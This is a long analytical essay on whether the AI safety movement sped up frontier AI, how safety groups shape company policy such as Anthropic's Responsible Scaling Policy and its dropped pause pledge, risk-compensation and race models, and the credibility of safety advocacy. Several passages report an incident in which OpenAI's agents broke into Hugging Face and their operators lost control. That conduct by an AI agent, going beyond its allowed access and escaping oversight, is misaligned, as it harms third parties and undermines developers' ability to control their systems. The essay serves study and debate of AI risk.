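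This argument is serious, and the founders' own words support its account of their motives. But critics tend to treat a long list of connections as proof of cause. An introduction at a conference may have made a company possible, or it may only have saved the founder a few months of asking other investors. The fullest case against Anthropic's founders, which calls them moderate accelerationists, is by an opponent who admits he left out the other side.

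### Would the race have happened anyway?

Large companies were already competing hard for AI researchers. OpenAI's emails from February 2016 list what rivals were paying or offering: $800,000 a year to one engineer at Facebook, a verbal offer of about $1.25 million to another researcher from Facebook's AI laboratory, and $765,000 in cash and shares to a scientist at Google. These companies wanted better products and didn't need Yudkowsky to persuade them that AI was valuable. Computer chips were improving, so training a given model became cheaper each year.

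Hao's reporting is the strongest evidence on the other side. She found that until ChatGPT came out, nobody except OpenAI was putting unlimited sums into scaling up language models, even in Silicon Valley. Google had invented the transformer, the design on which GPT is based, but its executives rejected a proposal from their head of research to pool the company's computing power for one giant model. By her account, OpenAI's rise required a rare mix of rich backers, an unusual ideology and Altman's talent for raising money.

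Both accounts could be true if the race would otherwise have come later. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given size halves every two years. A company willing to spend only a quarter of what OpenAI spent could then train the same model four years later. Cheaper hardware therefore makes it likely that someone would eventually have tried, but the delay could still have been several years if other companies were much more cautious about spending.

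Karnofsky later told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that faster progress is bad, all else being equal, but that OpenAI was probably more interested in the risks than the company that would otherwise have taken its place. This is a reasonable point against anyone who assumes that no other company would have replaced it. The point is weaker if the alternative was a slow-moving company like Google, even if its managers never thought about extinction.

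### From founding stories to months

To judge the damage, a critic needs two numbers for each company:

expected months lost = chance the company would not otherwise have existed × months by which it brought dangerous AI forward

The table uses invented numbers for someone who accepts most of the critics' argument and someone who accepts most of the replies.

| Company | Critic | Defender |
|---|---|---|
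| DeepMind | 50% × 12 months = 6.0 | 10% × 3 months = 0.3 |
| OpenAI | 70% × 24 months = 16.8 | 30% × 6 months = 1.8 |
| Anthropic | 90% × 6 months = 5.4 | 90% × 2 months = 1.8 |
| Total | 28.2 months | 3.9 months |

Both estimate a 90 per cent chance that Anthropic would not exist without the movement, because so many of its founders and early investors came from the movement. They disagree about what difference Anthropic made. Most of its founders would probably have kept building large models elsewhere, so the company has affected the speed of AI development mainly by attracting extra investment and putting pressure on rivals.

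OpenAI accounts for most of the difference between the totals. The critic agrees with Hao that nobody else was about to scale up language models, while the defender thinks Google or another company would soon have done so. Christiano's estimate of a few days for his own work doesn't settle this, because it covers only one researcher, and a company could have a much larger effect than any one of its staff.

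The rows also depend on each other. Without DeepMind, Altman and Musk would have had much less reason to start OpenAI, and without OpenAI, Amodei would have had no team to lead out of it. Anyone who thinks the movement was essential to DeepMind should therefore also raise their estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic. Thiel's roughly $2 million may have had larger consequences than any grant the field has made since.

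Competition can do harm that this formula leaves out. Two companies might reach dangerous AI in the same month that one company would have, but with less testing because each feared the other would get there first. A critic could accept the defender's figure of four months and still consider the race a disaster.

### The value of a lost month

The harm of losing a month depends on how many people would have spent it working on AI safety. Suppose dangerous systems are five years away and about 1,100 people work on safety until then, which gives 5,500 researcher-years. Without the movement, the world would have the critic's 28 extra months, making about seven years and four months. Matching those 5,500 researcher-years would then take an average of 750 people. If nobody had spent 20 years warning about AI risk, there might be far fewer.

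Asya Bergal makes a similar argument without numbers in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. She doubts that the acceleration was large enough to have deprived society of much useful time. She suspects that a slower world without the movement would have faced the same risks "more blindly" and with less time to prepare usefully.

The comparison changes if the alternative is a movement that raised the same alarm but refused to fund or staff the companies. That movement would have had 1,100 people working for the extra 28 months, or about 2,570 more researcher-years. So someone can believe that the movement should have existed, because it did more good than harm, and also that its help to the companies was a terrible mistake.

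It is unclear whether the field could have warned about AI risk without helping to create AI companies. Legg wrote in 2011 that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century", a year after he began trying to build it. Nobody in the field could have stopped readers of its warnings from concluding that they should build AGI themselves, but donors could have declined to invest in the companies.

Counting researcher-years also leaves out what governments, universities and the public might do with more time. But Christiano thinks some of the lost time was worth little. He argues that if AI had developed more slowly, cheap chips would have piled up and later progress would have been more abrupt, a problem known as hardware overhang. He guesses that avoiding this was worth more than all the extra work the safety community would have done with the added time. Critics answer that buying more chips leads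 manufacturers to build more factories, so the purchases may only increase the supply. People who expect AI to cure diseases would count the lives lost during a delay as a harm.

### Counting benefits as broadly as costs

Oliver Habryka, replying to the "strongly net negative" comment, argued that anyone who blames the movement for companies its ideas helped to inspire must also credit it with everything else those ideas helped to bring about. He cited its long public record of concern, its altruistic motives, and its position as one of the few places people turn to when they want to understand what to do about AI. He thought these might outweigh the harm from the acceleration, but also found it "pretty plausible" that the critics were right overall.

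It is fair to require critics to ask whether Google would have started the race later, but defenders must also ask whether other scientists would have warned about AI risk later. Some public awareness also came from the companies' own products, since ChatGPT persuaded many people that AI was powerful. Defenders who count that awareness as a benefit must also count the companies as part of the movement's record, including the time lost because of them.

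Money raises the same difficulty. The technology news site TNW cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees together hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away a tenth each year, that would be $37 billion, about 20 times what the whole AI safety field expects to receive in 2026. Most of it would presumably go to other causes, but even a small share could transform the field. Under Habryka's rule, this money counts as a benefit of having helped to create the companies. But it would shrink if the companies slowed down, so the field's budget would come to depend on the race the field is trying to make safer.

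On the documented evidence, the AI safety movement probably made frontier AI arrive earlier by more than the days or weeks that people argue about for individual research papers. A few months seems easy to believe, and a few years can't be ruled out. Whether this outweighs the movement's benefits depends mostly on how unprepared the world would have been without it.

### Why the past may not predict the next grant

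Someone who accepts the critic's 28 months can still doubt that the next training programme will speed up AI much. In 2010 a single investor could decide whether a company with an unfashionable aim got started. In 2017 one charity could give OpenAI half the annual sum that its head had requested from his main backer. By 2023, on the low end of Habryka's estimate, the world was investing $200 billion a year in AI, and another $10 million would have added 0.005 per cent. Bergal expects future acceleration to be much smaller than past acceleration for this reason. Investors can also now hear about AGI without attending a conference on the singularity.

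The argument works best for ordinary grants that train researchers or teach people about risk. It is less reassuring about a donor who backs another company that promises to be more careful than the existing ones. Such a company would still hire scarce researchers and give its rivals another competitor to beat, and the three foundings show how easily sincere concern for safety can lead people to start one. A government that also came to believe that someone will build AGI, and that it had better be the one to do so, could speed up the race more than any start-up because it has far more money.

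Past benefits are an equally poor guide to future ones. When hardly anyone had heard of AI risk, one book or conversation could bring a major donor into the field. Most politicians and journalists who deal with AI have now heard the warning, so repeating it to them will probably achieve less.

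## Do safety organisations change how AI companies behave?

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a policy, based on an idea from a small nonprofit, that committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Few other cases of a safety organisation influencing a frontier company are so well documented, from the first proposal to the point where keeping the commitment looked burdensome.

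### Four routes of influence

Safety organisations can influence a company through ideas it adopts, staff who share their concerns, outside evaluators who test its models, and competition between companies to look safe. In every case the company might have done the same thing anyway.

| Route | Evidence of influence | What coincidence would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Drafts, credits or letters show that the company worked from the organisation's proposal | The company was already writing a similar policy, or a government had asked for one |
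| Staff | Records show that a decision changed after particular people objected | The company hired those people because it had already decided to be cautious |
| Outside evaluators | The company delays or alters a release after a finding that its own tests missed | The evaluators confirm what the company already knew |
| Competition to look safe | Rivals copy a costly measure soon after one company adopts it, and customers ask for it | All the companies are reacting to the same law, incident or official request |

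Most of the useful evidence is in companies' private records. Outsiders see public statements and dates, and the dates can mislead. For example, Anthropic published its policy a week before the nonprofit published the general idea, so someone who had only the dates might conclude that the nonprofit had copied the company.

### Where the idea came from

The nonprofit is METR, which tests what AI models can do. In 2023 it was still a project of the Alignment Research Center, under the name ARC Evals, and METR became a separate organisation that December. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), it proposed that each developer should state in advance:

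- which dangerous abilities its current precautions could not handle;
- which precautions it would need for them;
- how it would test for those abilities in time;
- whether it would pause if the abilities arrived before the precautions;
- how outsiders could check that it was keeping its word.

One of METR's examples is a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer would have to stop users from getting that help and prevent anyone from stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If it could not prevent misuse by users, it would not deploy the model, even inside the company. If it could not secure the weights, it would protect them as well as possible and not develop any more models with such abilities until its security improved.

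METR hoped the proposal would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry. Development would stop if tests showed it was dangerous, and otherwise continue. METR acknowledged that this depends on the tests being accurate.

There is strong evidence that Anthropic took the idea from METR. Anthropic (2023) thanked ARC Evals for "instrumental" expertise and for a framework that inspired its approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also named ARC Evals and Paul Christiano, the RLHF researcher, as its model. Christiano supplied much of the intellectual content, according to METR, and Holden Karnofsky, who once held Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board, helped with the framing.

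It is hard to say what Anthropic would have done without safety organisations. Its founders already worried about catastrophe, and it based the safety levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy on the American government's rules for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic had also made voluntary commitments to the White House that overlapped with much of the policy. METR probably affected the form and timing of the policy more than whether Anthropic had one at all.

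### What the policies changed

Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic put its models of the time at level 2, for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were not yet useful to an attacker in those areas. Level 3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or textbook, or could act on their own to a limited extent. Anthropic left level 4 undefined, but promised to define it before reaching level 3.

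Anthropic said the system "implicitly" required it to pause training temporarily if its models became too capable for its safeguards. It expected this requirement to speed up safety work, because solving a safety problem would let it build the next model. It also hoped competitors would adopt similar rules, which it called a "race to the top". Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) repeated the commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

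Anthropic's own review of the results is mixed. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It began using the level 3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it calls reasonable cost. In some cases it applied the stricter safeguards even though it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. This is decent evidence that the policy affected decisions, because Anthropic could have used the uncertainty as an excuse to wait. But the account is Anthropic's own, and any company would have commercial and legal reasons to avoid helping someone make a biological weapon.

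Anthropic also reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies built similar filters. METR had predicted in September 2023 that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within months. The timing fits a race to the top, but politicians in Britain and California were discussing responsible scaling at the same time, so the companies may partly have been responding to that discussion. The frameworks later served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

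Anthropic's list of successes doesn't include any case where the policy made it pause training. The company may have prepared its safeguards in time because it would otherwise have had to pause, as it had intended. Or it may never have reached a point where keeping its promise required a large sacrifice.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause pledge

One of the three reasons Anthropic gives for rewriting the policy in February 2026 is that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

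Governments had also done less than the company hoped. One company may be unable to take some of the precautions for later levels on its own. The research institute RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company publishes safety goals and grades its own progress on them, but these aren't binding. It also publishes a report on the risks from its models every three to six months. Anthropic's announcement doesn't contain the word "pause". Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider it would no longer keep its commitment to pause, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic has kept revising its *Responsible Scaling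 Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word. Some now think that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. If they are right, the episode also gave rival companies less reason to make safety promises, because they would expect others to abandon theirs.

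Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. Admitting the problem was more honest. Still, a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when competitors don't pause, and Anthropic withdrew its promise in that situation.

METR had suggested in 2023 that a policy could let a developer continue if rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic instead changed the rules before it reached the higher levels, so it never had to declare this. Its risk reports are supposed to describe the gap between its precautions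 and those it recommends for the industry, and doing so could serve some of the same purpose.

METR's influence has lasted best in the practices that burden companies least. Companies still test for dangerous abilities and publish frameworks, and some governments now require them to. But Anthropic has removed the part of its policy that could have slowed the company down.

### Incidents, governments and customers

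Companies have reasons to be careful even without safety organisations. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), then working at OpenAI, list three in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*: customers prefer safe products, courts can make companies pay for harm, and regulators can punish them. They argue that all three are weaker in AI than in most industries. Customers can't easily tell how safe a model is, and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it. Safety organisations therefore have the most room to make a difference where the danger is hard to see or falls on outsiders, and less where customers can easily notice the problem, such as a rude chatbot.

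Incidents also make influence harder to estimate. If a company pauses training after something like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, it might have done so without outside pressure, because its own engineers could see that they had lost control. Safety organisations may still have affected how quickly people understood the incident and which remedies were already available. If a company that had no such incident adopted the same measure at the same time, and the details matched an earlier proposal, more of the change could be attributed to that proposal. A letter from employees is also better evidence of influence if managers then do something they had previously refused to do.

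Government involvement can also make it hard to tell whether a safety organisation changed what companies do. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to several layers of safety controls and audits. METR had hoped in 2023 that voluntary policies would lead to third-party audits, so the accord resembles what it wanted. But companies have good reasons to sign an accord that a president presents to them, regardless of who first had the idea.

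The economist Li Gan doubts that the accord will slow anyone down, because it has no penalties and doesn't limit speed. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three companies that each gain from arriving first but bear only part of the added danger. In the model, competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats the best human scientists, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power they put into research would extend this period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting speed, would cut the risk only to about 54 per cent.

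Those percentages are not forecasts, because they follow from assumptions that Gan took from a scenario or chose for illustration. Gan's comparison between policies is more useful. If only one company slows to the agreed pace, its rivals slow only partway to it, and the industry gets only some of the benefit. This supports Anthropic's complaint that it could achieve little alone. It also suggests that a safety organisation would do more good by getting every company to accept a limit than by persuading one company to promise more.

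### Can evaluators lend approval they shouldn't?

An outside evaluator needs a company's permission to test a model before release. The company can decide how long the test lasts and which version the evaluator sees, and an evaluator who publishes a harsh report may not get another invitation. The company can still truthfully say that independent experts tested its model.

The more flaws a safety test can find, the more it should reassure people when a model passes. Suppose 20 of every 100 new models have a dangerous flaw, and a thorough test would find 60 per cent of the flaws. Then 88 models pass, and 8 of those are dangerous, so passing the test lowers the chance of a flaw from 20 to about 9 per cent. If the company allows only a few days and limited access, and the test finds just 20 per cent of the flaws, then 96 models pass and 16 of those are dangerous. Passing now lowers the chance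 only to about 17 per cent, but the company could describe both tests in the same words in a press release.

Anthropic's new policy illustrates the difficulty. In certain circumstances, it requires outside experts to review the company's risk reports. These reviewers must have no major conflicts of interest and must see a text with few or no redactions. These are good conditions, but Anthropic appoints the reviewers. In February 2026 it said that its current models did not yet require a review, though it was running trials.

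METR replies to this kind of criticism that it never claimed voluntary policies were enough. In 2023 it said they would be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI", but were a first step companies could take before governments acted. Some readers still feared that people would treat the policies as a substitute for regulation, so METR revised its proposal a month later to explicitly reject that idea. It also admitted that evaluations might miss early warnings or raise constant false alarms.

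METR also argues, more positively, that regulators will eventually need tests that work and people who know how to run them, and that voluntary policies give everyone practice. This argument has held up fairly well, since several governments now require companies to publish frameworks. But today's evaluators still depend on the companies. They could reduce the risk of false reassurance by publishing the terms of their access and what they were unable to test, and a legal right to test models would let them work without a company's invitation.

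### Risk compensation

Safety work can also change companies' behaviour for the worse. Suppose each step in developing AI, such as releasing a new model, carries a 2 per cent risk of disaster, and companies take ten steps. Safety research then halves the risk of each step. If companies respond by taking twice as many steps, the total expected risk is what it was before:

10 × 2% = 20 × 1% = 0.2 expected disasters

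| Risk per step | Steps taken | Expected disasters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 0.20 | 18.3% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.10 | 9.6% |
| 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 14.0% |
| 1% | 20 | 0.20 | 18.2% |
| 1% | 30 | 0.30 | 26.0% |

Full risk compensation occurs when people respond to a safety measure by taking enough extra risk to cancel out its benefit. A well-known 1975 study claimed that drivers had largely done this with safer cars by driving more dangerously. Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) suggests that RLHF may have had a similar effect, if it made companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

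Trammell shows that full compensation can happen even with a single company and no race. In his model the chance of surviving the AI's release is e^(−C/S), where C is how capable the AI is and S is the amount of safety work that others have done. The company chooses C to maximise

chance of survival × (C + k)

where k is how much better the company thinks life without AI would be than a catastrophe. The best choice works out as C = S − k, or zero if that is negative. The next table shows what happens when safety work doubles from 2 to 4.

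| Situation | Capability chosen | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Company thinks life without AI is as bad as catastrophe (k = 0) | Rises from 2 to 4 | Stays at 37% |
| Company thinks life without AI is better than catastrophe (k = 1) | Rises from 1 to 3 | Falls from 61% to 47% |
| Company thinks life without AI is worse than catastrophe (k = −1) | Rises from 3 to 5 | Rises from 22% to 29% |
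| k = 0, but technology limits capability to 1 | Stays at 1 | Rises from 61% to 78% |

The result for k = 1 is uncomfortable because most people would say that life without AI is better than a catastrophe. In this model, a company with that preference responds to safety work by taking so much more risk that a catastrophe becomes more likely, because it values the extra capability more than the safety it gives up. But the model assumes a particular formula for survival, and Trammell doesn't claim to know how large the effect is for AI.

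The last row matters most in practice. A company can't compensate if it is already going as fast as it can. One commenter on Trammell's post thinks AI companies are in this position now and may stay there, in which case safety work simply makes everyone safer. Trammell guesses that companies are showing little restraint now, but that this has a good chance of changing once AI offers both enormous benefits and large risks.

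Policies like Anthropic's original one deliberately include some risk compensation. A company that must pause until it has a safeguard can continue as soon as someone invents it, so the safeguard speeds up development as well as making it safer. This is what Anthropic meant by using safety work to "unlock" further scaling. The same research speeds up a company less if it would have continued anyway. Dropping the pause pledge may therefore have made development more dangerous while making each new piece of safety research more clearly beneficial.

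### When do race models predict it?

Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds models of competition over AI, reaches the same conclusion for companies in a race. A small safety breakthrough may leave the total risk unchanged if rivals were holding back, because each can then be more aggressive, but it reduces the risk if they were already at the limit of what they could build. In the group's model, a breakthrough could even raise the total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that the group thinks are highly unlikely to hold in practice.

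*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds more scope for harm in a race between two states. In this draft, each state gradually learns about a technology and decides in each period whether to use it. The most powerful version available gives the best chance of winning but the highest risk of a disaster that hurts both sides. A weaker version is safer because the state understands it better. A state that waits long enough can master the technology completely, but its rival may win first.

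The outcome depends partly on enmity, which is how bad losing to the rival is compared with suffering the disaster. In one example, losing is 30 per cent as bad as the disaster. If each use of the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20 per cent, both states can settle into not using it until they have mastered it. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both use it at every stage. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make the race more dangerous overall, while a much deeper cut would make it safer.

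So the model predicts harmful risk compensation when three conditions hold together:

- fear of disaster is keeping competitors from using the most dangerous technology;
- the improvement is big enough to remove that fear but too small to remove most of the danger;
- enmity is low enough for them to have been holding back in the first place.

When enmity is high, states are more likely to be using their most powerful technology already, so making it safer is more likely to help. But in this model, greater enmity either increases the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged.

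Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing a small safety improvement until they can offer a large one, or work on making less powerful versions of the technology safer so that states prefer them. This advice would be hard to follow because researchers would need to know how close rivals were to using the technology. The model also assumes that leaders understand the risks and regard disaster as worse than defeat, but an executive who underestimates the danger may never have been holding back.

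An older model from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concentrates on the size of the leader's advantage. As Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, explain it, when every company knows the others' abilities, the winner's level of safety is

safety = lead over the second company ÷ enmity

with a maximum of 1, which means no risk of disaster. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, the winner chooses a safety level of 0.25 and has a 75 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Halving enmity to 0.4 raises safety to 0.5. Bova and colleagues propose to do this by having companies promise in advance to give away a large share of any enormous profits, so that losing costs them less. In their version, a promise to give half to causes that every company values as highly as its own profits would halve the effective enmity.

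*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) uses another race model and also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. If these models are roughly right, organisations that make losing less damaging, or help rivals agree on limits, could reduce risk without encouraging anyone to go faster.

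### An experiment with people in a race

Race models assume that competitors calculate their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 points, and tied players shared it.

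Winning unsafely could cost a player everything earned in the race. The chance of this setback was

maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

and the maximum was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Someone in the 60 per cent group who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine and won would have a 40 per cent chance of losing it all. Players who lost the race ran no such risk.

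The analysis covers 338 people. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent rather than 60, and that people who liked risk in a separate test would choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe almost equally often at both levels of maximum risk.

The strongest other pattern they found was imitation. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. When the two were level and a player had last played Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 80 per cent. People who began with Unsafe also tended to keep choosing it.

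The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was the opposite, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, and they warn that the results don't prove that one player's move caused the next. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, funded Han's work.

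The experiment offers weak evidence about risk compensation, which it did not directly test. Cutting the maximum risk from 90 to 60 per cent barely changed how often players chose Unsafe, whereas full compensation would have made them choose it one and a half times as often. The safer rules would therefore have led to fewer setbacks. Players may have been following their opponents rather than calculating the odds, and companies with professional advisers might calculate more carefully. Players also bore all the risk of their own choices, whereas a company that caused a catastrophe would harm everyone, including careful rivals. An experiment with a shared disaster would be closer to the situation the race models describe.

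## Does safety work make AI policy more credible or less?

A safety organisation can influence a law only if people in government will listen to it. That depends on its legitimacy, or how far officials, experts and the public think it has a right to be heard. Expertise helps because few legislators have staff who understand AI. Independence helps too, because officials who have heard from an AI company's lobbyist will want to hear from someone with no financial stake in the company. A record of sound predictions gives people reason to believe later ones, and a proposal with supporters in both parties can survive an election.

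These advantages can conflict. Working at a frontier company gives people expertise but makes them less independent. A scientist who issues a frightening warning may get public attention but lose the respect of other scientists.

An organisation's reputation also affects others linked to it. An official who can't assess every group's research may judge a group by its donors or friends instead. Many safety organisations have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and time available. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange badly damaged the movement. Officials could therefore refuse to meet a safety group because of its links to the movement, even if it never took his money.

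Good work can help other groups in the same way. In August 2026 METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Even The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION*, a hostile account of the safety movement, treats the investigation as technical backing for the 1,300 AI company employees who had just signed an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development.

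### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from biased decisions, misinformation and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether it has this effect on ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, all in the United States except for 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, another read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ in content but not in tone.

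Participants then rated various outcomes. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed their ratings in an early experiment and in the last and largest one.

| What people rated | Early experiment | Last experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| How much present harms would matter (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
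| How likely present harms are (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

Statistical significance here is adjusted for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. The only result that supports the critics is the fall of 0.42, which disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with more people. Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, even after reading about catastrophes.

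This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public care less about present harms. But critics are often more worried about legislators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told POLITICO in 2023 that Congress might give AI one burst of attention and then lose interest. If he is right, a hearing about biological weapons could replace one about discrimination even if voters care about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

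Some critics add that talk of extinction creates hype, which attracts investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry. This is persuasive for 2023 but less so for the 2010s, when people who worried about AI risk helped start and fund AI companies.

Some people who want stronger regulation have a different complaint. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work at advocacy, policy and campaign organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. They say people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, the warnings may do little to harm other causes or to advance AI safety.

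### Do radical groups help or hurt moderate ones?

Most AI safety organisations have worked quietly with officials and companies, but a few, such as PauseAI and Stop AI, campaign in public. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat by an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned violence. The incident raised the question of whether one person's conduct could discredit researchers who had nothing to do with it.

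Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. It could make moderates look reasonable by comparison, or make the whole movement look dangerous. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people that compared these possibilities. Participants read about one campaign group and then about a second, moderate group whose description was the same for everyone. The researchers varied whether the first group had radical aims and whether it used radical tactics, such as damaging property.

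In the first experiment, about animal rights, radical tactics cut average support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, while support for the moderate group rose from 5.01 to 5.25. The radical group lost about four times as much support as the moderate group gained. In the second experiment, about climate change, support for the moderate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a different scale, and willingness to act on its behalf from 48.9 to 53.1. The moderate group's gains in support were small in both experiments, at about 0.14 standard deviations.

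Other studies found different effects. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two smaller experiments. A radical flank raised support for moderates in the first and reduced support for the radicals in the second. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes a larger experiment with 8,001 people in France. Extreme protests reduced support for both the protesters and climate policies, and did not increase support for the moderate group. Yet Anthropocene Magazine (2025) covered an experiment in which extreme protests increased concern about climate change, and only the activists lost support. A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, found effects in both directions and concluded that violence makes harm to moderates more likely.

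These results apply only partly to AI. The radicals in AI safety mostly have radical aims, such as a ban on superintelligence, and pursue them with books, letters and peaceful protests. Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics helped the moderate group but radical aims had almost no effect on support for it. So their experiments don't show that a demand for a ban makes a modest reporting rule look more reasonable. If an activist did turn to violence, the review suggests that moderate safety groups would be more likely to suffer than to gain.

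The experiments also presented the two groups as separate and asked about them within minutes of each other, which Simpson and colleagues say probably made participants more likely to contrast them. But AI safety groups often share donors and former staff, and their opponents work hard to present them as one network. Legislators may also react differently from survey participants, because they can meet the moderates and question them.

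### Did the 2023 pause letter damage the field?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the companies didn't stop. In *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (The Irish Times, 2024), a Bloomberg columnist wrote that the letter was probably the peak of the AI safety movement and that the movement had died in May 2024. As evidence, the columnist noted that senators wanted to support AI research, stock markets were at record highs, and an economist who had signed the letter now expected AI to have only modest effects on growth.

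The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" probably made the AI safety movement less credible. It asked for a six-month pause that AI companies were very unlikely to accept, so its failure made the movement look weak. Elon Musk's launch of xAI soon after he signed it also gave critics a reason to doubt the signatories' motives. But the letter didn't predict a disaster within six months, so the lack of one doesn't show that the signatories were wrong.

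How much a quiet period should damage someone's credibility depends on what they predicted. Suppose an official thinks there is an even chance that a group understands the danger, and that otherwise there is no danger at all. If the group says a disaster has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, three quiet years should reduce the official's confidence in the group only from 50 to 48 per cent:

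0.98³ ÷ (0.98³ + 1) = 0.48

If the group had put the chance at 50 per cent a year, the official's confidence should fall to 11 per cent. Real officials don't do this calculation, and may remember only that somebody predicted the end of the world. Advocates who give clear probabilities and dates can at least be judged fairly.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* describes how concern about AI grew after the Hugging Face break-in and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could wipe out humanity. According to the pollster David Shor, the importance voters gave to AI rose as much in one week as in the previous year, though AI still ranked only 22nd of the 39 issues on his list. About 64 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Nate Soares, who campaigns on that risk, had arranged to meet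 one member of Congress, but about six came with questions.

This change shows that any damage the letter did to public opinion was temporary or small. It isn't evidence that the letter helped, because events caused most of the change. Damage to officials' trust in safety groups is harder to rule out, because nobody seems to have measured that trust before and after the letter.

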